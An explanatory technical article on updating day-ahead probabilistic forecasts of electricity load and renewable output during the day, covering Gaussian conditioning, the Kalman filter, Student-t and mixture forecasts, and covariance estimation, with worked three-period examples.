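# Revising a probabilistic forecast during the day: conditioning, error correction and retraining

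## What a day-ahead distribution contains and what there is to revise

A day-ahead forecast covers every hour of the next day. It might predict how much electricity a region will use, how much its wind farms and solar panels will produce, or how many calls a call centre will receive. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution of possible values instead of a single number. By mid-morning, meters have recorded the first hours, and the forecaster can use those readings to revise the forecast for the rest of the day. The time of the revision is called the update time, and the hours after it are the remaining horizon. The surprise is the observed value minus the forecast value.

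The law sets part of the timetable for electricity. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* (2013) requires network operators to publish a forecast of the next day's wind and solar output by 18:00 Brussels time. They must update it during the day, with at least one update at 8:00, and publish the actual or estimated output within an hour of each period. The rule for total consumption is looser. Operators must publish the day-ahead forecast two hours before the day-ahead market closes and update it when something significant changes. The forecasts must be in megawatts, and the regulation does not mention probabilities.

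*Nearest Neighbor Functional Curve Completion* (Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski, 2026) describes why revisions matter to grid operators, who use the evening forecast to decide which power stations to have ready the next day. In Texas, the operator then adjusts output every five minutes and can commit extra plants if updated forecasts show they are needed. The paper's opening example is a wind farm on 26 June that was forecast to produce middling output all day. Its output was above the forecast through the night and early morning, then returned to the forecast level between 8am and noon. It is not obvious what such a morning implies for the evening. The paper's method gave a narrow distribution for 1pm and an almost flat one for 8pm.

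### A day of three periods

Take a day with only three periods: morning, noon and evening. The evening before, a forecaster issues a normal distribution (the bell curve) for the load in each period, with means of 10, 12 and 11 gigawatts and a standard deviation of 2 gigawatts every time. The forecaster also states how the errors go together, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring periods and 0.64 between morning and evening. Multiplying each correlation by the two standard deviations gives the covariance matrix:

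| | Morning | Noon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 4 | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| Noon | 3.2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Evening | 2.56 | 3.2 | 4 |

The morning value is 13, which is 3 above the forecast mean, or 1.5 standard deviations. If the forecast is right, about 13 mornings in 100 land at least that far from the mean in either direction, so this is not unusual.

The correlation between two periods is multiplied by 0.8 with every step between them, which gives 0.64 at two steps. Researchers often assume this pattern. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) generates artificial forecast errors this way because real errors tend to persist. A correlation of about 0.8 is also realistic for at least one load series. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (Yao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the power draw of a cluster of 448 graphics processors and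 finds correlations of 0.84 to 0.90 between consecutive errors. Wind power fits the pattern less well. Across 181 sites, *Probabilistic Spatiotemporal Modeling of Day-Ahead Wind Power Generation with Input-Warped Gaussian Processes* (2024) finds that the correlation drops quickly up to a gap of eight to ten hours and rises again beyond twelve, and that the size of the gap alone does not describe it adequately.

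### What separate hourly forecasts leave out

Many forecasts give only quantiles for each hour, without the correlations between hours. A quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability. For the morning in the example, the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 7.4, 10 and 12.6. These quantiles describe the marginal distribution, which is the distribution of one hour taken alone. A joint predictive distribution covers whole trajectories of the day, so it also describes how the hours depend on each other.

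Suppose the forecaster had issued only the three hourly distributions, and the morning value turned out to be 13. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the evening value would be certain to be 14. If they were perfectly negatively correlated, it would be certain to be 8. If they were independent, the evening forecast would stay at 11 with a standard deviation of 2. The hourly quantiles are identical in all three cases, so we can't use them to tell which one applies. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds generally. For any two or more periods with continuous hourly distributions, different joint distributions can have those same hourly distributions but give different probabilities for events spanning several periods.

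The day's total is one such event. Its mean is 33 gigawatts whatever the correlations, but its standard deviation is 5.5 with the correlations of the example and 3.5 if the periods are independent. The probability of a total above 40 is therefore 10% with the correlations and 2% without them. Adding up the three 90% quantiles gives 40.7, but the true 90% quantile of the total is 40.0 with the correlations and 37.4 without them.

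Ignoring dependence between hours can also make a reserve too large. Yao and colleagues wanted a reserve that would cover the largest excess over the scheduled load in the next 24 hours, with a 10% chance of falling short. When they drew each hour independently from their model's hourly distributions, the simulated load fluctuated far more than the real load did. The resulting reserve of 9.43 kilowatts was too large and fell short only 3.3% of the time. Rearranging the same hourly distributions to follow the order of past errors reduced the reserve to 7.59 kilowatts and raised the shortfall rate to 7.6%.

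An hour-by-hour score will not reveal this kind of fault. In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) took the hourly forecasts of three pretrained models on 14 forecasting tasks and kept every sampled value at its hour, changing only which values belonged to the same trajectory. They regrouped the values using the pattern in the example, where dependence weakens by a constant factor with each hour of separation. With 100 trajectories, a score aimed at dependence between hours improved by about 22%, while every hourly score stayed the same by construction. The energy score, which assesses the whole trajectory, improved by less than 3%, so even a joint measure can be rather insensitive to dependence.

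Forecasters still have reasons to leave out the joint distribution. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recount that the developers of Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model, moved from sampled trajectories to quantiles in later versions and reported better accuracy and much faster runs. Quantiles for each hour are enough for a question about a single hour, but they don't include the relationship between hours, which is needed to revise the evening forecast in light of the morning.

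### Bayes' rule for a partly observed day

With a joint distribution in hand, the revision follows from the definition of conditional probability. For the three-period day, with x₁, x₂ and x₃ for morning, noon and evening:

p(x₂, x₃ | x₁) = p(x₁, x₂, x₃) / p(x₁)

The left side is the density of the remaining periods given the observed one. The numerator is the joint density from the evening before, with the morning's actual value filled in. The denominator is the same forecast's density for that morning value, which the forecaster finds by integrating the joint density over all possible noon and evening values. Once the morning is known, the denominator is a single number. The rule takes the slice of the joint distribution at x₁ = 13 and rescales it so that its probabilities sum to one.

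Given a morning reading of 13, the density of 14 at noon and 13 in the evening is the joint density at (13, 14, 13) divided by the density of a morning at 13, which is 0.0064 / 0.0648 = 0.099. Before the reading it was 0.038, so this high afternoon is now 2.6 times as plausible. The density of an afternoon exactly on the original forecast, with 12 at noon and 11 in the evening, has fallen from 0.066 to 0.015. If the forecaster had assumed independent periods, the joint density would have been a product of three factors, the morning's factor would have cancelled, and the noon and evening densities would not have changed.

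Bölat, Palensky and Tindemans (2025), in *The Living Forecast*, state the problem in this form for household electricity use and rooftop solar power, but make every density also depend on the inputs to the day-ahead forecast, such as the weather forecast, the calendar and the previous day's readings. Those inputs are the same on both sides of the equation, so it cannot take in a new weather forecast at ten in the morning. A practical obstacle, they point out, is that the conditional distribution generally does not belong to the same family as the original, especially when a neural network produced the original. Gaussian distributions are an exception, and for them the ratio reduces to two short matrix formulas.

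### What a forecaster can do with the morning

Conditioning applies Bayes' rule to the distribution already issued. It assumes that the distribution was right and that a morning value of 13 was among the outcomes it allowed for. A cruder method, which needs no joint distribution, corrects the remaining hours by the recent error. For instance, adding half the error moves the evening from 11 to 12.5. Re-inference runs the trained model again with newer inputs and unchanged parameters, which is how the forecaster incorporates a new weather forecast. Retraining estimates the parameters again with newer data, which makes sense if the model itself is out of date.

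Bölat and colleagues favour conditioning and list drawbacks of the alternatives. Separate intraday models take work to train and maintain, and they may contradict the day-ahead forecast. Retraining on a sliding window needs more data as the time resolution gets finer. Simple corrections treat each hour separately. The paper's experiments do not test these drawbacks. To isolate the effect of the update, Bölat and colleagues compared the conditioned forecast with the same forecast left unrevised, and they report a gain of up to 25% over that baseline.

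### Measuring whether a revision helped

The usual measures can be calculated from just the forecast distribution and the observed value. Below, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and F is that of the forecast. For the example morning, with mean 10, standard deviation 2 and an outcome of 13, the results are as follows.

| Measure | Definition | For the morning |
|---|---|---|
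| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies | The forecast gives 16% to values above 12, so about 16 in 100 such mornings should exceed 12 |
| Sharpness | How concentrated the distribution is | 90% interval: 10 ± 1.645 × 2, a width of 6.58 |
| Interval coverage | Share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval | 13 is inside the 90% interval (6.71 to 13.29) and counts as 1; it is outside the 80% interval (7.44 to 12.56) and counts as 0 |
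| PIT value (probability integral transform) | Probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome | Φ((13 − 10) / 2) = 0.933 |
| CRPS (continuous ranked probability score) | Area under the squared gap between F and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome | 2 × (1.5 × 0.866 + 2 × 0.130 − 0.564) = 1.99 |
| Negative log-likelihood | Minus the logarithm of the density at the outcome | −ln 0.0648 = 2.74 |

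A forecaster who issues the same very wide distribution every day can be perfectly calibrated but of little use. The usual principle, stated in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022), is to make the distribution as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Yao and colleagues give an example of intervals that were narrow but poorly calibrated. One of their models, fitted mostly to months when the cluster was less busy, gave 90% intervals with an average width of 5.4 kilowatts for the day ahead, and only 63.4% of outcomes fell inside them. A second model, which used the previous 24 hours as input, gave intervals twice as wide that covered 87.6% of outcomes. It also had a better CRPS, 1.46 against 1.75.

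PIT values test the whole distribution, while coverage tests only one interval. A single value of 0.933 is not enough to judge calibration, but over many days the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near both ends, the distributions are too narrow.

CRPS and negative log-likelihood reward calibration and sharpness in a single number, and lower is better for both. Both are proper scores, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the true distribution. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give the closed formula behind the CRPS line in the table:

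CRPS = σ × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

Here σ is the standard deviation, z is the surprise divided by σ, and φ is the standard normal density. CRPS has the same units as the forecast, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error, which here would be 3. For a normal distribution, the negative log-likelihood grows with the square of the surprise, so it penalizes a far-off outcome much more heavily than CRPS does.

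Negative log-likelihood can also score several hours at once. By Bayes' rule, the conditional density of the remaining hours is the density of the whole day divided by that of the morning. Taking logarithms turns the division into subtraction, so the whole day's score is the morning's score plus the score of the conditioned remainder. If noon and evening turn out to be 14 and 13, the morning scores 2.74 and the conditioned remainder 2.31, for a total of 5.05. Without conditioning, the remainder would have scored 3.27, so the revision improved the score by 0.96. If the afternoon instead returns to 12 and 11, the conditioned forecast scores 4.20 and the unrevised one 2.71. Even a correct revision scores worse on some days, so only an average over many days can show whether it works.

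Hourly coverage is also a poor guide to coverage of whole trajectories. Terrén-Serrano and Ludkovski revised forecasts for simulated Texas wind farms at noon, and their hourly 90% bands contained 90.1% of the individual five-minute readings that followed but the entire remaining path in only 38.7% of cases. With 144 independent readings, the second figure would have been practically zero, so the errors evidently come in long runs. Even so, a grid operator who assumed that output had a 90% chance of staying within the band for the rest of the day would be badly wrong.

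Scores from different update times also need to be compared with care. Bölat and colleagues plot each measure against the update time, averaged over the hours still to come. Those hours change as the day goes on, and some are easier to forecast than others. Solar output is zero after sunset, for example, which is why they dropped the readings after 17:00. A CRPS that falls through the afternoon may therefore reflect easier hours. A fair comparison scores the revised and unrevised forecasts on the same hours, and a sequence of revisions within one day needs further tests.

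## Conditioning a Gaussian forecast on the hours already observed

A Gaussian forecast stays Gaussian after conditioning, so the revision only has to produce a new mean and a new covariance matrix. Split the day into observed hours (subscript o) and remaining hours (subscript r). The forecast means split into μₒ and μᵣ, and the covariance matrix splits into blocks. Σₒₒ holds the variances and covariances of the observed hours, Σᵣᵣ holds those of the remaining hours, and Σᵣₒ holds the covariances between the two groups. Σₒᵣ is Σᵣₒ with rows and columns swapped. With xₒ for the readings, the update is:

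G = Σᵣₒ Σₒₒ⁻¹

new mean = μᵣ + G (xₒ − μₒ)

new covariance = Σᵣᵣ − G Σₒᵣ

G is the gain, and xₒ − μₒ is the surprise. The exponent −1 marks a matrix inverse, which does the work of division. When only one hour has passed, Σₒₒ is a single variance and the whole update is ordinary arithmetic. In the three-period day the morning came in at 13, a surprise of 3:

| | Forecast | Gain | New mean | New variance | New standard deviation |
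|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 12 ± 2 | 3.2 / 4 = 0.8 | 12 + 0.8 × 3 = 14.4 | 4 − 0.8 × 3.2 = 1.44 | 1.2 |
| Evening | 11 ± 2 | 2.56 / 4 = 0.64 | 11 + 0.64 × 3 = 12.92 | 4 − 0.64 × 2.56 = 2.36 | 1.54 |

The covariance between noon and evening also falls from 3.2 to 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.56 = 1.15. The mean of the two periods' total rises from 23 to 27.3, and its standard deviation falls from 3.8 to 2.5.

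Observing one hour reduces the forecast variance by the square of the correlation, which is 64% for noon and 41% for the evening. The standard deviation falls by a smaller percentage, and this reduction shrinks quickly as the correlation drops. At a correlation of 0.5, it is only 13%.

### Where the formulas come from

If two jointly Gaussian quantities have zero covariance, they are independent. The derivation depends on this property, which most other distributions lack. The noon value minus 0.8 times the morning value has covariance 3.2 − 0.8 × 4 = 0 with the morning value, so the two are independent. This difference has mean 12 − 0.8 × 10 = 4 and variance 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.64 × 4 = 1.44. Noon is therefore 0.8 times the morning value plus an independent quantity with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.2. Observing the morning doesn't change the distribution of that quantity, so a morning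 reading of 13 gives a noon forecast with mean 10.4 + 4 = 14.4 and standard deviation 1.2.

The general case works the same way. Let e = xᵣ − G xₒ. Its covariance with xₒ is Σᵣₒ − G Σₒₒ, which is zero when G = Σᵣₒ Σₒₒ⁻¹. With this G, once xₒ is known, the only uncertainty left in xᵣ is that of e, whose covariance is Σᵣᵣ − G Σₒᵣ.

Part of the result holds without the Gaussian assumption. *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter* (Chiani, Petris and Win, 2026) uses least squares to derive the same kind of update for noise with any distribution. The new mean is the linear estimate with the smallest error variance, provided the means and covariances are right. With Gaussian errors, it is also the conditional mean, and together with the new covariance it describes the whole conditional distribution.

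### What the update needs and what it costs

The forecaster needs the day-ahead means, the full covariance matrix and the readings, but doesn't have to refit or rerun a model. According to Bölat and colleagues, inverting Σₒₒ takes on the order of T′³ operations for T′ observed periods. The remaining multiplications take on the order of (T − T′) × T′² operations for a day of T periods. At midday, each of these comes to about 1,700 operations for hourly data and about 3 million for five-minute data, which a laptop does in milliseconds.

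A forecaster can do most of that work the evening before by computing G and the new covariance for every planned update time, since neither depends on the readings. At each update, the forecaster then only has to multiply the surprises by G, which takes 144 multiplications for an hourly forecast updated at noon.

### One reading at a time

Suppose the value observed at noon is then 14.0. The forecaster can start from the revised forecast, which had a noon mean of 14.4, a noon variance of 1.44 and a covariance of 1.152 between noon and evening. The surprise is −0.4 and the gain is 1.152 / 1.44 = 0.8. The evening mean moves from 12.92 to 12.92 − 0.32 = 12.6, and its variance falls from 2.36 to 2.36 − 0.8 × 1.152 = 1.44, a standard deviation of 1.2.

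Alternatively, the forecaster can update the original forecast with both readings at once. The surprises are then 3 and 2. Inverting the two-by-two block for morning and noon gives gains of 0 and 0.8, so the evening forecast is 11 + 0 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 12.6, again with a standard deviation of 1.2. The two methods agree because both apply Bayes' rule to the same readings, whether in one step or two. *On State Estimation in Multi-Sensor Fusion Navigation* (2024), a paper about combining a vehicle's sensors, proves this equivalence for linear Gaussian systems in general, provided the measurement errors are unrelated over time.

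Updating the forecast one reading at a time requires comparing each new reading with the revised mean and using the revised covariance. Adding 0.8 times the original noon surprise of 2 to the revised evening mean would wrongly give 14.52, because it counts the morning's information twice.

The gain on the morning is zero because of this particular covariance matrix. When correlation shrinks by a constant factor with each step, earlier readings add no information once the latest one is known exactly. Real errors seldom follow this pattern precisely, and with most matrices the earlier hours keep some weight.

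### The Kalman filter

Engineers have used this recursion, called the Kalman filter, since 1960 for tracking, navigation and much else. The filter assumes that a hidden state evolves by a fixed linear rule with random disturbances, and that the readings depend linearly on the state. At every step it predicts the state, compares the prediction with the reading, and corrects the prediction by the gain times the difference. This difference is the surprise, which engineers call the innovation.

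The running example fits this form exactly. *p-Markov Gaussian Processes for Scalable and Expressive Online Bayesian Nonparametric Time Series* (Kom Samo and Roberts, 2015) gives the state-space version of a Gaussian process with exponentially decaying correlation, in which each deviation from the mean is a constant times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. In the example the constant is 0.8, and the noise needs a variance of 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44 to keep the overall variance at 4.

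1. The morning's error is 3, with no uncertainty.
2. The predicted noon error is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, with variance 0.64 × 0 + 1.44 = 1.44.
3. The predicted evening error is 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92, with variance 0.64 × 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.36.
4. Noon arrives with an error of 2, so the predicted evening error becomes 1.6, with variance 1.44.

Adding the forecast means gives the same 14.4, 12.92 and 12.6 as before, but the forecaster stores only one error and one variance instead of a matrix. Kom Samo and Roberts point out that each update takes the same amount of computation however many readings have come in, whereas direct conditioning takes more with every reading.

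Summarising past errors in a small state restricts the covariance. A state with a single number suits errors that change abruptly from hour to hour. Kom Samo and Roberts prove that a process cannot be both smooth and summarised by its latest value alone, except in the trivial case of a constant offset. For smoother errors, the state must also include the rate of change, and perhaps higher derivatives. If a wind farm's errors were more alike fourteen hours apart than ten hours apart, the state would have to be larger still.

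The filter also treats the decay factor, the variance of the fresh noise and the variance of the reading error as known. Chiani and colleagues note that in practice people tune the two variances by trial, often by looking at the innovations. If the fresh-noise variance is too small, the filter responds slowly to change, and if it is too large, the estimates become jumpy. Re-estimating these three parameters during the day would be retraining.

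### Noisy, late and missing readings

So far the readings have been exact. The European transparency rules accept estimated wind and solar output, and an estimate can be off. Suppose the morning reading equals the true load plus an independent error with variance 1. Its covariance with the noon load is still 3.2, since the reading error has nothing to do with noon, but its variance is now 4 + 1 = 5. The gain for noon falls from 3.2 / 4 = 0.8 to 3.2 / 5 = 0.64. With R for the covariance matrix of the reading errors, the gain is in general:

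G = Σᵣₒ (Σₒₒ + R)⁻¹

The appendix of *Numerical Gaussian process Kalman filtering* (2019) sets out the update in two steps, writing down the joint Gaussian of the true values and the readings and then conditioning on the readings. In the example, the noon forecast becomes 13.92 with a standard deviation of 1.40, and the evening forecast becomes 12.54 with 1.64. These standard deviations are for the true load. To predict the noon meter reading, the forecaster has to add the reading variance, which gives a standard deviation of 1.72. The morning estimate also moves, to 10 + (4 / 5) × 3 = 12.4 rather than to the reading of 13, since part of the surprise was probably reading error.

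Measurement noise also makes the morning reading useful again once noon is observed, because each inexact reading helps correct the other. If the noon reading is 14, with the same error variance, the gains for the evening forecast are 0.17 on the morning reading and 0.53 on the noon reading. The evening forecast then has a mean of 12.58 and a standard deviation of 1.37.

When a reading is missing, the forecaster deletes its row and column from the covariance matrix of the observed hours, conditions on the remaining readings, and estimates the missing hour along with the later ones. With an exact noon reading of 14 and no morning reading, the best estimate of the morning is 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 11.6.

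The forecaster can condition on a late reading when it arrives, and the final forecast does not depend on the order of the readings. In the noisy case, suppose the noon reading of 14 comes first and moves the evening forecast to 12.28. The morning reading of 13 then arrives, 1.72 above the revised morning estimate of 11.28. Its gain on the evening is 0.17, which brings the evening forecast to 12.58, as before. This late update is possible only if the forecaster has kept the missing hour in the covariance matrix.

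Meters sometimes report only a total. If morning and noon arrive as a single figure of 27, the total is 5 above its forecast. Its variance is 14.4 and its covariance with the evening is 5.76, so the gain is 0.4 and the evening forecast becomes 13.0 with a standard deviation of 1.30. Separate readings of 13 and 14 would have given 12.6 and 1.2, because they show that the excess was already shrinking by noon.

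Chiani and colleagues give an algorithm for conditioning on several readings that processes them one at a time, so each step needs only a division, not a matrix inverse. The errors in the readings must be independent of each other. If one faulty transformer biases a run of readings, those readings have to be processed together as a block.

### The new spread does not depend on the surprise

The new covariance does not depend on the values of the readings. The textbook chapter on the Kalman filter in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) also states that the covariances evolve independently of the data. In the example, the standard deviation for noon is 1.2 whether the morning was 10 or 13.

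A morning of 20 is 5 standard deviations from the forecast, which gives less than one chance in a million to a morning at least that far out. Most people would conclude that something unusual was going on and that the afternoon was harder to predict than usual. The Gaussian update moves the noon forecast to 20 but leaves its standard deviation at 1.2, the same as after any other morning.

### Student-t forecasts

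The Student-t distribution repairs this at almost no cost. It looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how heavy they are; as ν grows the distribution approaches the Gaussian. A multivariate version has a centre μ and a scale matrix Σ, which plays the role of the covariance matrix. (For ν above 2, the actual covariance is ν / (ν − 2) times Σ.) Ding (2016), in *On the Conditional Distribution of the Multivariate t Distribution*, proves that its conditional distribution is again a Student-t, with the same new centre as in the Gaussian case, ν + k degrees of freedom after k observed hours, and a new scale matrix of:

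(ν + d) / (ν + k) × (Σᵣᵣ − G Σₒᵣ)

The quantity d is the squared standardised surprise, (xₒ − μₒ)ᵀ Σₒₒ⁻¹ (xₒ − μₒ), where ᵀ turns a column into a row. For one observed hour, d is found by dividing the surprise by the scale and squaring the result. The next table uses the example's covariance matrix as the scale matrix, with ν = 5.

| Morning | Surprise | d | Factor | New centre for noon | Student-t 90% interval | Gaussian 90% interval |
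|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 5.0625 / 6 = 0.84 | 12.4 | ± 2.14 | ± 1.97 |
| 13 | 3 | 2.25 | 7.25 / 6 = 1.21 | 14.4 | ± 2.56 | ± 1.97 |
| 20 | 10 | 25 | 30 / 6 = 5 | 20 | ± 5.21 | ± 1.97 |

The interval after a quiet morning is still a little wider than the Gaussian one because of the heavier tails. If the noon reading is then 14, close to its revised forecast, d for the two readings together is 2.36 and the factor for the evening drops back to 7.36 / 7 = 1.05.

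Ding's proof also shows why the formula behaves this way. One can generate a Student-t day by drawing a random level of volatility for the whole day, then drawing a Gaussian day at that level. If the level were known, the ordinary Gaussian update would apply. The forecaster never sees the level, but a large surprise in the morning is evidence that it is high. Averaging over the possible levels, given that evidence, produces the factor. On average the factor is above one, since the heavy tails make large values of d fairly common.

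According to *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes* (2018), the revised uncertainty is larger than the Gaussian one when d is greater than the number of observations and smaller when d is less. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, report that the extra flexibility of a Student-t process requires no more computation than a Gaussian process and helps most when the covariance structure changes. But the Student-t process assumes a single level of volatility for the whole day, so a meter fault at eight in the morning widens the evening forecast just as much as an unsettled day would.

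### Where the covariance matrix comes from

Every gain so far has come from the covariance matrix, which the forecaster has to estimate. The simple method is to compute the sample covariance matrix from an archive of past day-ahead forecasts. The forecaster subtracts the forecast from the outcome for each hour of each past day, multiplies the errors of every pair of hours within a day, and averages the products over the days.

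The covariance matrix is hard to estimate because it has so many entries. *Cholesky-based multivariate Gaussian regression* (2021) models errors in temperature forecasts for Innsbruck at ten lead times, which requires 55 distinct variances and covariances. A full day requires 300 at hourly resolution and 4,656 at quarter-hourly resolution. With fewer past days than observed hours, the estimated Σₒₒ has no inverse and the update can't be computed. Even with considerably more past days, the formula understates the remaining uncertainty, because chance patterns in a short archive look like real dependence. For Gaussian errors with a known mean of zero, 30 past days and 12 observed hours, the variance it gives for a remaining hour is on average only 60% of the true conditional variance.

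The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the sample matrix with a simpler one, often the same matrix with all its covariances set to zero. If the simple matrix has a weight of a quarter, the example's covariance between morning and noon falls from 3.2 to 2.4 and the gain from 0.8 to 0.6. The noon forecast then moves only to 13.8, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Keeping the original matrix and giving every reading an error variance of 1.33 would produce the same gains, so shrinkage amounts to trusting the readings a bit less.

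*Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026), a paper on day-ahead electricity prices, estimates the matrix by shrinkage, with some entries set to zero in advance. It uses the matrix to weight the forecasts of several models, but the estimation problem is the same. The estimate comes from each model's errors on its own training data. These tend to be smaller than errors on new days, so an archive of the forecasts as issued is a better source when one exists.

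A single covariance matrix for the whole year may be wrong on most days. *Scalable Fitting Methods for Multivariate Gaussian Additive Models with Covariate-dependent Covariance Matrices* (Gioia, Fasiolo and colleagues, 2025) fits a 24-hour Gaussian model to 2,520 days of electricity load and lets the covariance matrix vary smoothly with the day of the year. In March the errors were largest at 7am and 6pm, when demand climbs fastest, while in August they had a broad peak around 4pm. Morning and evening errors were much less correlated in March than in August, so a morning error of the same size should change the evening forecast much less in spring than in summer.

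To keep the matrix valid, the better-performing version by Gioia and colleagues uses a modified Cholesky decomposition. This writes each hour's error as a weighted sum of the errors earlier in the day plus a fresh error with its own variance. In the example, the noon error has a weight of 0.8 on the morning error, and the evening error has weights of 0.8 on the noon error and 0 on the morning error. Both fresh errors have a variance of 1.44. The weights are the gains for updating the next hour when all the earlier ones are known. Letting all 300 entries vary with the season would have taken 3,000 parameters, so Gioia and colleagues removed the weakest seasonal effects in steps. Keeping more than 80 of these effects hardly improved the score on 2011 data. They chose that number using the same year, so the score is somewhat optimistic.

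*Additive Covariance Matrix Models* (2022) describes a related model for electricity demand net of local generation in the regions of Great Britain, in which the covariances depend on the weather as well as on time. It beat two non-Gaussian models with fixed correlations on the log score, CRPS and a score for dependence between regions, but the non-Gaussian models predicted extremely high quantiles better. Its covariance matrix covers dependence between regions at the same moment but not over time, so the results support letting the covariance vary but don't test this across the hours of a day.

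Neural forecasters can learn the covariance matrix during training. Bölat and colleagues build it from a fixed dictionary of daily patterns, 100 for a 24-hour day, and the network sets how strongly each pattern varies on a given day. Their forecast is a mixture of many Gaussians. They compared this matrix with a diagonal one, which has no covariances within each Gaussian. For both household consumption and solar output, forecasts with the pattern-based matrix were better and improved more when given the morning's readings. The published comparison uses days simulated from the trained models, but the paper reports the same ranking on real data.

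A model's errors can remain correlated even when it takes in the latest reading at every step. *Better Batch for Deep Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2023) shows this for consecutive one-hour-ahead errors of DeepAR, a widely used neural forecaster, on two hourly series. Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors*, train networks to output a covariance matrix across time steps and then apply the conditional formula to the latest errors. They keep the matrix manageable by describing many series through a few shared factors plus independent noise. Over nine datasets, CRPS for the sum of all series improved by an average of 13.8% with one type of network and 6.9% with another.

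Some datasets had large losses in accuracy that the averages don't show. The first network did worse on exchange rates, where its CRPS rose from 0.0068 to 0.0117, and the second did worse on electricity and road traffic. On the hourly series that Zheng and Sun examined closely, the learned correlations were mostly mild, and strongest around 17:00 each day. Correlations are probably stronger in day-ahead errors, because these networks received the previous hour's value before making each forecast. A day-ahead forecast is made before any of the day's values are known, so a mistake about the weather can persist for hours, leaving more for the morning's readings to correct.

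## Conditioning a mixture of Gaussians

Some days can go one of two ways. Suppose a large factory has an even chance of closing tomorrow. If it stays open, the forecaster expects 10, 12 and 11 gigawatts for the morning, noon and evening of the three-period day. If it closes, the forecaster expects 6, 7 and 6. A single Gaussian would put the most likely noon load at 9.5, which suits neither case. A Gaussian mixture can keep the two cases apart, because its density is a weighted average of several Gaussian densities, the components:

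p(x) = w₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + w₂ N(x; μ₂, Σ₂) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here N is the Gaussian density with the stated mean and covariance matrix, and the weights w add up to one.

Conditioning turns a mixture into another mixture. The forecaster updates the mean and covariance matrix of each component as if it were the whole forecast, using the single-Gaussian formulas. The forecaster also multiplies each weight by fₖ, the density that component k gave to the observed hours, and rescales the weights:

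new wₖ = wₖ fₖ / (w₁ f₁ + w₂ f₂ + … + w_K f_K)

Both steps follow from Bayes' rule. Under component k, the density of a whole day is fₖ times the conditional density of the remaining hours. The numerator of Bayes' rule is therefore the sum of these products, each weighted by wₖ, and the denominator is the sum of the wₖ fₖ. Wang, Shen and Liu (2017) write out the proof in *A Conditional Model of Wind Power Forecast Errors*.

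### An open or a closed factory

Both components have a standard deviation of 2 in every period, and for now we assume the periods are independent within each component. The morning reading is 9. Its density is 0.176 under the open-factory component and 0.065 under the closed-factory one, so the weight of the open factory rises from 0.5 to 0.176 / (0.176 + 0.065) = 0.73. The noon reading is 11, and its densities are 0.176 and 0.027, so the weight rises to 0.73 × 0.176 / (0.73 × 0.176 + 0.27 × 0.027) = 0.95.

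The evening mean is the weighted average of 11 and 6. The evening variance is 4 + w(1 − w) × 5², where w is the weight of the open factory. The second term comes from uncertainty about which case applies.

| | Weight of the open factory | Evening mean | Evening standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening before | 0.50 | 8.5 | 3.20 |
| After the morning reading | 0.73 | 9.66 | 2.99 |
| After the noon reading | 0.95 | 10.73 | 2.29 |

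The components have not changed. When the covariance matrices are diagonal, every gain is zero and only the weights can change. The evening forecast still changes because the mixture has a correlation of 0.55 between morning and evening, which comes entirely from the uncertainty about the factory. Once one weight reaches 1, this correlation disappears and later readings have no effect on the forecast.

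When both components have the covariance matrix of the running example, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring periods, the weight after the morning reading of 9 is again 0.73, but the two evening means also move, from 11 to 10.36 and from 6 to 7.92. The evening forecast becomes 9.70 with a standard deviation of 1.88. At noon, the forecaster has to compare the reading of 11 with the revised noon means, 11.2 and 9.4, using the revised standard deviation of 1.2. The weight rises only to 0.87, because the morning reading had already provided part of the information in the noon reading. The evening forecast is then 10.07 with a standard deviation of 1.25. The two components now have evening means of 10.2 and 9.2, so it hardly matters which is right.

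With a mixture, unlike with a single Gaussian, the spread of the revised forecast depends on the reading. The next table shows this for the version with independent periods.

| Morning reading | Weight of the open factory | Evening mean | Evening standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 8.5 | 3.20 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 9.66 | 2.99 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 10.91 | 2.11 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 11.00 | 2.00 |

A morning reading halfway between the two cases leaves the uncertainty about which one holds unchanged, and a higher reading reduces it. A reading of 20 is five standard deviations above even the open-factory mean, yet it produces the most confident evening forecast in the table. The weights depend only on how well each component fits the reading relative to the others, so they can't be used to detect that all the components are wrong.

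### Mixtures fitted to past wind and solar output

Wang, Shen and Liu applied the conditional formula to forecast errors. They fitted a mixture to actual outputs and forecasts together, using simulated hourly data for wind farms in the eastern United States. They then found the distribution of the actual output in a given hour by conditioning on the forecast, not on output measured later in the day. This distribution is useful because the size and shape of the errors vary with the forecast level. At one farm with a capacity of 1,014 megawatts, the largest error four hours ahead was 654 megawatts. Wang, Shen and Liu generated tens of thousands of scenarios within milliseconds by sampling directly from the conditional mixture. A copula, which models the dependence separately from the hourly distributions, would have needed extra transformations.

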